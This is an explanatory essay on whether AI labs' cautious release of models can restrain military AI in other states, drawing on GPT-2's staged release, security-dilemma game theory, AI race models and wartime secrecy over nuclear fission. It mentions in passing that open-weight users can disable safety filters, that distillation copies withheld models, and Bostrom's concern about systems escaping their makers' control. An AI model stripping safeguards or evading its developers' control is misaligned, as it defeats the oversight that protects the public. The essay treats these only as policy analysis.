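# Can cautious release by leading AI labs restrain military AI in states that do not share the caution?

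## What do AI labs hold back, and what have they promised about armies?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They keep some models inside the company, release others only to selected users, and sometimes publish research papers without the data or code needed to repeat the work. They usually say they hold material back because someone could use it to do harm. They often have commercial reasons for secrecy too, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

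Armed forces also develop AI, for uses such as intelligence analysis, cyber operations and weapons, and they disclose far less about it than the labs do. A defence ministry may buy a model from a frontier lab, buy one from a domestic rival, download a publicly available one, or have its own engineers build one. A lab's caution affects some of these options much more than others, so it is an open question whether that caution can restrain military AI in states that do not share it. Those states may include the United States, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters, as well as China, Russia and others. The labs' promises about armies are narrow, covering only their own products and customers.

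### Publication, release, use and safety

Writers on AI often run together four practices that differ a good deal in what they could do about an army.

Publication norms concern the sharing of research results. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) recounts how early leaders in machine learning deliberately created a norm that researchers share their advances, so that others can check them and build on them. Cautious publication norms make exceptions to this openness. The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, a white paper that draws on views from across the research community, offers six recommendations for publishing new work while limiting the harm it might do. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counts the technical paper and the training code among the components that make a system easier to replicate.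 A lab that withholds a model but explains in detail how it was made therefore still helps any reader with enough computing power to replicate it.

Release norms are shared expectations about when, to whom and in what form a lab makes a model available. No standards body sets them, and Solaiman found that developers largely decide for themselves.

A usage policy governs what customers may do with a model once they have access, but it doesn't bind anyone else. It might let a defence ministry use a model to summarise documents but not to pick targets. Most of what labs have said about armies concerns usage policy, and some labs have withdrawn earlier bans on military work.

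A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking measured dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The lab tests whether a model can, for example, help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a computer network without human help. If the results pass a threshold set in advance, the lab commits to tightening security or narrowing access before going further. This can lead it not to release a model, which is perhaps why people confuse safety frameworks with release norms. But the model's capabilities trigger the safeguards, so a lab may follow its framework fully while selling the same model to its own country's armed forces.

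*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, draws on discussions with more than 200 experts. It reports that the developers of the most advanced models routinely take measures against political, criminal and violent misuse, but that the major companies have been inconsistent in both their efforts and their openness about methods. Smaller firms commonly told the researchers that concerns about dual use, where civilian technology also has military or harmful uses, were rarely a top priority.

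### Who holds the weights

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer's control over the model therefore depends mostly on where the file is kept.

Solaiman arranged the generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 on a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, and only a small group of staff may know it exists. The developer of a fully open system publishes its weights, training data and code. Most of the practical questions concern systems between these two extremes.

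Under server access, the weights stay on computers that the lab controls. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software query the model, and receive only the answers. The lab can log requests, limit their number, filter the replies and close accounts. Some APIs also let customers train the model further on their own data without receiving the weights. This is the strongest control a lab can keep while still having customers, though some information still gets out. Solaiman mentions that outsiders worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running tests through its API.

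Open weights are parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that releases them permanently gives up nearly all control, because it cannot recall files from other people's machines. Solaiman notes that developers have difficulty tracking misuse of downloadable models and that users can more easily weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters. The remaining obstacle is that the largest models will not run on ordinary consumer hardware, which is a much smaller barrier for a government than for a hobbyist.

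Restricted release means giving a model only to selected users. Solaiman calls this gating and treats it as a separate choice from where the weights are held, since a lab can restrict either server access or downloads. A lab can later revoke access to its own servers, though it cannot detect every shared password or screen. Restricted downloads depend on every recipient's discretion, because one approved user can send the file to someone else. Solaiman still considers gating a useful, if imperfect, barrier. It can fail quickly. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

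Withholding a model's weights does not stop a developer from trying to copy its abilities through distillation. The developer sends the model a large number of prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The copy is likely to be best at whatever the prompts covered. A lab that serves its model from its own computers can prohibit distillation and close accounts whose queries look suspicious, but it cannot take back answers it has already given. Only a model that no outsider can query is safe from distillation, and restricted release reduces the risk by limiting how many people could try it.

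### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The practice of holding back language models goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 and the decision not to release the full model of 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from some 8 million web pages, and found that it could write coherent passages on topics common in its training data. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (originally reported as 117 million), and also withheld the training data and training code.

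According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, many machine learning researchers saw the secrecy around GPT-2 as a deliberate attempt to create hype, and many felt it damaged academic openness by making the work harder to replicate and verify. But people in AI policy were mostly pleased that somebody had begun to develop norms for research with harmful uses, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

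OpenAI aimed to delay others from gaining the capability and did not claim that it could stop them. It acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers were able to reproduce and publish the results, but said its strategy would limit the initial set of organisations that might do so and give the research community more time for discussion.

In May 2019 OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters, partly because it believed many actors could already train something similar. It called its approach staged release, which meant publishing the models of a family gradually and using the time between stages to assess their properties and the effects of each release. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, and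 the universities of Oregon and Texas studied the models under agreements with the company.

Research by groups at Cornell and Middlebury informed OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 model. Cornell's survey participants rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI treated the small increase between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury group showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence of anyone carrying it out.

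Other groups built similar models during the nine months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. But the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their text generator GROVER, and the software company Hugging Face also declined to release some of its models. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes two student efforts. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking with other researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

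In August OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible." Its evidence was that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, although several organisations had built the systems to train one. By November others had released larger models, but OpenAI completed its staged release anyway, mainly to give the field a full test case.

Solaiman and colleagues explained why coordination had been hard. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether, or how soon, other labs would have something comparable. Afterwards it was largely unable to learn how far replication attempts had got, since research groups keep results private until they publish. The effect of one group's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide, so Solaiman and colleagues recommended that AI organisations open channels for sharing this information. Conditions were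 nonetheless favourable, because the other groups were academics and companies with a culture of publishing and no military stake in the outcome, and some of them could be persuaded.

States were already a minor part of the analysis. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into low-skilled individuals, people with moderate programming skills, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. They judged the last group the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe, because OpenAI was monitoring public forums and governments don't make their plans there. They added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The people who designed staged release expected it to "primarily affect the low and middle ends of the actor distribution", so they did not expect it to restrain a state.

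GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and labs now withhold far stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2022 found that large companies moved towards closed or limited access after GPT-2, while language models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed closer to fully open.

### Where the norms stop

The labs' norms grew out of a concern with misuse, which Boulanin and colleagues define as the intentional use of a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. This definition covers a fraudster with a chatbot account and an army that uses a civilian product in war, but not a defence ministry that trains a model for its own purposes, because the ministry is then the creator and intends the use. A private lab's publication norms, release norms, usage policies and safety frameworks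 do not apply to that ministry unless it adopts them.

Even when an army uses a civilian product, the maker's wishes may have little effect. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of DJI, the leading seller of commercial drones, which has stated its unequivocal opposition to the weaponization of its products. Armed forces have still used its drones on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine. A sold drone is more like a downloaded model than one on a lab's server, so the comparison does not cover every form of access. But it shows how little a stated policy does by itself once someone else has the product. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance among AI developers will not be enough, and that governments must act together to set minimum standards.

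Governments have so far tended to treat civilian and military AI separately, in both law and diplomacy. For example, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public or private organisations (Article 2(3), Council of the EU text). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but kept the wording of this exemption, as reproduced in *Article 2 Scope*.

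Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one system for both civilian and military purposes must still comply with the act. The armed forces can still use that system for defence, and the act does not cover their use. If a police force later takes over a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies to that system from then on. According to a contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, it is hard in practice to tell national security, which the act exempts, from public security, which it covers.

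The legislators gave their reasons in recital 24, part of the act's preamble. National security remains the sole responsibility of the member states, and the legislators considered public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI, including its use to apply lethal force.

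## By what routes could a lab's caution reach a foreign military?

A lab has no authority over a foreign army, so its caution can affect one only indirectly, by limiting what the army can obtain or by changing what people in the other country believe and do. This might happen in five ways. Denial means the army cannot get the model or method at all, and delay means it gets an equivalent later. Reassurance means a government sees restraint abroad and becomes less afraid of falling behind. Example means scientists, companies and eventually officials in the other country adopt the same norm. Groundwork means labs develop tests and forms of reporting that states can later build into their own agreements. A lab can't pursue all five at full strength, because denial requires secrecy, while reassurance requires letting foreign governments see what the lab is doing.

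### Denial

Physicists attempted denial with nuclear fission on the eve of the Second World War. The most careful account of when it could work for AI is *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Shevlane and Dafoe (2020). They asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help people defend against misuse. They set military instability aside and had mostly fraud and disinformation in mind, but much of their reasoning also applies to armies.

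They argue that an attacker gains little from a publication if it would have had the knowledge anyway, whether from its own research, another attacker, or a different research group that was about to publish. It also gains little if it lacks the skill and resources to apply the knowledge. The actors who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Withholding research can therefore hurt only an army in that zone, because a weak army couldn't have used the research and an army with first-rate researchers behind it doesn't need the lab's help.

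Which groups a lab's caution affects depends on what the lab withholds. New scientific ideas matter most to capable groups that were close to finding them on their own. Code matters more to less capable groups, since strong engineers can reconstruct it from a good paper. Weights matter most to those who cannot afford the computing power for training. So a rich state with good engineers probably loses more when a lab withholds its methods than when it withholds its weights, and the reverse is probably true for a poorer state. Shevlane and Dafoe concede that states may be the hardest actors to affect. They add that many groups could rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the research community could have come up with the paper's original ideas.

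Denial also fails as soon as another supplier can provide the same capability. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and disregard the frequent argument that withholding is pointless because someone else will publish soon. That is a sensible way to choose a norm, but what a foreign army can get depends on the least cautious supplier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, found large disparities in safety practice between developers and between jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

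Secrecy can hurt defenders too. Publishing a software flaw often helps defence, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. By contrast, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker, and that publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without protecting either. They tentatively suggest that AI research is less like the software case than many AI researchers assume, mainly because misuse often exploits habits that people cannot easily give up, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Military uses presumably vary in this respect. A model that finds software flaws is useful for both attack and repair, so a lab that withholds it from everyone also leaves the flaws unrepaired. Releasing it only to defenders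 is an attempt to avoid this problem.

### Delay

A lab can more easily delay a foreign military's access to a capability than deny it altogether. Delay can work even if other groups eventually match the model, as long as the lab is ahead and somebody uses the extra time well.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) explains how a lead over rivals allows a developer to be cautious. Suppose an AI system works, but its developer needs another six months to build and test ways of controlling it. If the developer's lead is longer than that, it can wait. In a close race, someone less careful would overtake it if it waited. Bostrom argues that openness about source code and science makes the race closer, because once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. A lab that withholds a model but publishes its methods may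 therefore lose the lead it needs to be cautious. Bostrom was writing about superintelligent systems that might escape their makers' control, which are very different from targeting software, but a lead gives developers time in the same way in both cases.

The value of the delay depends on the capability. If a model is good at breaking into computers, defenders can use the delay to repair their systems. For an autonomous weapon there may be no equivalent repair, and the delay helps only if governments use it to negotiate or prepare. Researchers can measure how far one country's best models lag behind another's, but the lag does not by itself show that anyone's caution caused it.

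A lab can also undermine its own delay by announcing that it has something too dangerous to release. Foreign ministries then learn that the capability is achievable and probably worth paying for. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities makes it easier for a government to see when it would need to take control of an AI project. He had nationalisation in mind, but a foreign government could also learn from the same information.

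### Reassurance

The theory behind reassurance is much older than the AI labs. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself often leave other states less safe. Between the world wars, for example, Britain wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy also threatened every other state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended. According to Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Jervis had explained how states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

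Reassurance would reverse this process. If a lab in one country held back and a rival government concluded that the country was not about to gain a decisive advantage, that government would feel less pressure to hurry its own programme. Whether it then slowed down would depend on what it wanted, as a simple game illustrates.

Two states each choose between restraint and racing on some military use of AI. The table gives one state's payoffs in two versions of this game, and the other state faces the same payoffs. The numbers are illustrative, but their order follows the two games that Jervis used. The assurance game is the one he called the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit.

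| Game and choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 2 |

The games differ only in that the 3 and the 4 swap places. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state most prefers to race alone. By racing, it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival restrains itself and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so racing is better whatever the rival does. If one state restrains itself first and its rival can see this, the rival races and gets 4, while the first state gets 0.

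In the assurance game, both states like mutual restraint best. The same unilateral step now gives the rival a choice between 4 for restraint and 3 for racing, so a rival that sees the step and expects it to last will restrain itself too. But if neither state can see what the other is doing, each has to act on how likely it thinks restraint is. Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to its rival restraining. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A state that is only 60% confident will race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation requires *p* to be above 2, which is impossible, so racing is better however confident the state is.

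Officials do not always consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### What a lab can change in the game

The players in this game are states, and a lab's behavior is at most evidence of what its home state will do. Suppose a rival government thinks that state is equally likely to show restraint or to race, and then learns that the lab has withheld a powerful model. If labs would do this 80% of the time in a state that was showing restraint and 40% of the time in a state that was racing, the rival should raise its estimate of the probability of restraint from one half to two-thirds, which only just reaches the threshold.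 If labs withhold models equally often in both cases, the rival should not change its estimate. The second assumption may well be closer to the truth, because a lab can keep a model from the public and still sell it to its own country's armed forces.

The rival must also expect the restraint to last. Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors or even their own later selves, and the same is true of companies. Bostrom notes that a policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can reverse it. A promise to withhold the technology is weak for the same reason, since the developer can reverse that too.

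A lab could also reduce the harm to a state that holds back while its rival races. Jervis thought fear of this outcome was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. If its payoff in the assurance game rises from 0 to 1, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also hold back falls from two-thirds to one half. Around 1960, some American defence analysts argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, since a less vulnerable rival has less reason to panic. Similarly, a lab that helps people everywhere fix their software makes it a little safer for any state to hold back on cyber weapons.

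Denial also reduces what a state can gain from racing alone. If that gain in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 4 to 2.5 and nothing else changed, each state would most prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 3. The game would become an assurance game, but each state would need to be 80% confident that the other would show restraint. This is perhaps the best argument for combining denial with reassurance, but it holds only if the rival cannot get the capability elsewhere.

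Jervis also argues that a prisoner's dilemma repeated without a fixed end becomes more like the assurance game, because a state that exploits its rival now gives up later cooperation. He recommends inspection and breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check the other at every step and loses little if the other cheats. Staged release roughly follows this pattern, but a lab that takes the steps alone gets nothing in return, and a foreign army has no reason to let the lab inspect it.

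If both sides racing is the worst outcome for everyone, as people who expect a catastrophe from AI believe, the game becomes what Jervis calls Chicken. A player who is sure the other will race does best to give way, so visible restraint gives the rival a reason to keep racing.

Real governments fit none of these games exactly. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that these two games seldom capture the problem that scholars use them to explain. The numbers don't identify which game the United States and China are playing. They do show that anyone who believes in reassurance has to establish that the rival would prefer mutual restraint to winning and that the lab's behaviour is real evidence about its state.

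### Races with many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with any number of competitors and varying degrees of care, which a game with two players and two choices leaves out. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

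Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that cuts its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety.

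The formula gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, and an 80% chance with five teams. Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk to zero. But if the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk with two teams is about 67% at full enmity and 42% at half. The risk is higher because a leader that can see a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

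Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information could make the race more dangerous. A cautious lab that publishes its latest test results might therefore add to the pressure on everyone. But the researchers admit in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, and lower enmity always makes the race safer in their model.

Unlike states, their teams also cannot attack each other, so ignorance does them no harm. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how much this matters. Most of its contributors take artificial general intelligence to be a system that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of tasks. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable.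 Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it feared that a rival's attack could soon disarm it, even if such an attack were technically impossible.

Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques, goals and project governance, is wary of openness about science and code when advanced AI is close, and sees both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities. Distinguishing between kinds of openness seems the most promising way for a lab to try both to withhold technology from rivals and to reassure them. Unfortunately, a rival's planners probably care most about capabilities, where his advice is least definite.

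### Whether "arms race" is the right description

The term "arms race" may be misleading. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military competition in AI doesn't meet the usual definition. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's criterion of abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rival states, typically above 10% a year compared with a normal 4 to 5%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget. That estimate is now old, so the spending test needs repeating with current figures. His other argument, which doesn't depend on military budgets, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons.

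Scharre thinks the security dilemma is a better description, but that the competition is dangerous anyway. Armed forces may hand over more decisions to machines merely to keep up with an enemy's speed, and may put systems into service before testing them properly. His example, which predates the present competition in AI, is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people.

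If Scharre is right, a cautious lab could do some good by making a foreign army less hurried, even if the army goes on buying AI. Labs also have reason to be careful with their language, because Scharre warns that claims of an arms race may encourage other states to take shortcuts.

### Example

Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), divided the life of an international norm into three stages (emergence, a "norm cascade" and internalisation), each driven by different motives. According to adambrown.info's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reading notes on the article, a norm begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people convinced that something must change, who use existing organisations to win others over. The first states to adopt the norm do so for domestic political reasons. Once enough states have adopted it, the norm reaches a tipping point,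 and others adopt it under international pressure even without a domestic movement for it.

An AI lab's caution would pass first to scientists abroad, then to the companies that employ them, and then to officials with some influence over the armed forces. The Munich student's change of mind about GPT-2 suggests that the early steps are plausible. But *Beyond the Binary* describes disparities which suggest that norms for model release are still emerging even among developers, and are far from a cascade among states.

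The last link, to the military itself, is the weakest. A foreign company could copy a lab's safety framework in full and still supply its own army, as the original lab can. A state might endorse a norm in public while secretly continuing a programme that violates it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A norm can also spread widely without reaching the states that matter most. The campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions won wide support despite opposition from great powers, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined either of the resulting treaties.

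It is also easy to mistake other behaviour for a norm. According to the adambrown.info notes, Finnemore and Sikkink reason circularly, because they infer a belief from a practice and then use the belief to explain the practice. It would be a similar mistake to infer a norm of caution from a Chinese company's decision to keep a model closed. The company may have learned caution from American labs, or it may want to charge for access or have instructions from its government. Evidence for the example route would have to show that people changed their plans because of the norm, even though this put them at a disadvantage.

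### Groundwork

Groundwork is less ambitious than the other four routes because it doesn't require a foreign army to hold back. Labs develop methods for testing whether a system is reliable or dangerous and for reporting the results, and governments may later use these methods for their own purposes. Even a commander who only wants to win has reason to want weapons that work. Scharre therefore suggests that states share information about how they test military AI and invest visibly in testing. He calls such investment a costly signal, meaning that it is more convincing than words because it takes money and effort. Testing needed much improvement when he wrote. A RAND study that Congress had required in 2019 found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

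In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states would need such preparation. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses overlap so closely that checking an agreement would expose a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, rather than limit AI itself. The cartel could use watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols, for instance. They think companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant products and shut other firms out of valuable markets.

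Here a lab could contribute through how it builds and documents its own systems, which it controls. But states have to want the results, and a military that needs to know how a drone behaves under electronic jamming may have no use for a test of whether a chatbot gives harmful advice. Some of the tests could also help the wrong side. An army could use a good test of whether a model can break into computer networks to choose a model for doing so. Bostrom supports sharing safety techniques provided that not too much else leaks out with them.

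## Has scientists' restraint ever held back a state's weapons programme?

Two episodes come closest to what cautious AI labs are attempting. In 1939 and 1940, nuclear physicists tried to keep their results on uranium from Nazi Germany. They failed at first, then withheld a measurement that Germany badly needed, though historians disagree about how much this mattered. In 1974 and 1975, molecular biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments, just as a new treaty banning biological weapons was coming into force. The pause had no visible effect on the Soviet Union, which was secretly using the same methods to develop weapons.

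### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, before anyone knew how to make one. He had thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike further nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy in science and thought his chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the versions he then had in mind.

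In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart pieced together what happened next from the physicists' papers and from interviews. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that chemists and physicists in Europe had discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. If fission also released neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested keeping the work secret.

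On 2 February Szilard wrote a very tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He mentioned the danger of bombs in the hands of "certain governments" and said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing. They had decided nothing, and he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

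The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay publication.

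By the end of the month Szilard and his friends had a workable scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical or that anyone could keep such results secret, but he went along with the scheme.

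Joliot's group cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. This was a misunderstanding, because the Washington group had seen only neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this the next day, but Joliot replied that he favoured publishing at once. The Columbia group then stopped withholding its papers and asked the *Physical Review* to print them.

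According to Weart, Joliot's group had several reasons for refusing. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. If someone else published first, his group might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed a much nearer prospect than a bomb. And as far as the French could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They would have found it more plausible from Fermi or Bohr. In a letter of 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement but that it would have to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question. That condition was reasonable, but his own refusal made such an agreement impossible.

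### What the French paper set off

On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* published the French group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began his own experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov, who later directed the Soviet bomb project, and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Weart concludes that the paper triggered government-supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

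Secrecy in Paris would probably have delayed the German programme by months rather than prevented it. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then measuring how many neutrons fission releases, a difficult experiment that needed a powerful source of radioactivity, so an agreement between them might have kept the number out of print for a while. But fission itself was already public, and newspapers were speculating about uranium bombs. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out that a nuclear reactor would run if they could find the right material to slow the neutrons down, and none of them published this.

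### The American review of papers

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its physicists kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard completed a paper in which he calculated that a reactor was probably feasible, but he withheld it from publication. In April he asked Joliot to reconsider, citing reports that Germany was preventing publications on uranium.

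He also wanted the American government to act. He and Albert Einstein had helped bring about an official committee on uranium, and he suggested to its chairman that young physicists might need extra pay for giving up publications. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

They did so two months later, after a serious slip. Louis Turner, at Princeton, had predicted that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay his paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of this process without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

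Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a division of the National Research Council. He persuaded a committee there to consider the problem of publishing fission research, and began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. Under his plan, editors sent papers on fission to the committee, whose members circulated them by post. The committee cleared harmless papers for publication and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the plan covered all American fission research, without any government involvement.

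Several things had changed since 1939. German troops were pursuing what was left of the French army, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The proposal now came from a committee of the National Academy instead of a few refugees. Like Szilard's scheme, it promised authors credit for their discoveries. It was also easy to enforce, because nearly all important American physics papers went to the *Physical Review*.

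### Did the missing measurement mislead Germany?

The most valuable result that the Americans withheld was probably a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to.

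In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen reported their own measurement, from which German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The project abandoned carbon for deuterium, the rare form of hydrogen in heavy water, but never obtained enough. Weart argues that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

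Other historians, notably Mark Walker, give the missing figure less weight. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle realised in 1941 that impurities such as boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, could explain the poor result. On this account, German army officials knew that very pure graphite might work but judged it too expensive to make, and thought heavy water from occupied Norway would be enough. The Americans had the same problem with boron, and in January 1941 the US National Bureau of Standards was working on ways to deal with it in a block of graphite for Szilard.

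The two accounts are partly compatible. If German officials already had Hanle's explanation, they didn't need Fermi's paper to correct the error, but a published figure might have persuaded them that pure graphite was worth the money. That would still have given them only a reactor, and in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb was too far off to affect the war. Withholding the measurement may therefore have delayed a German reactor, but it probably didn't prevent a bomb.

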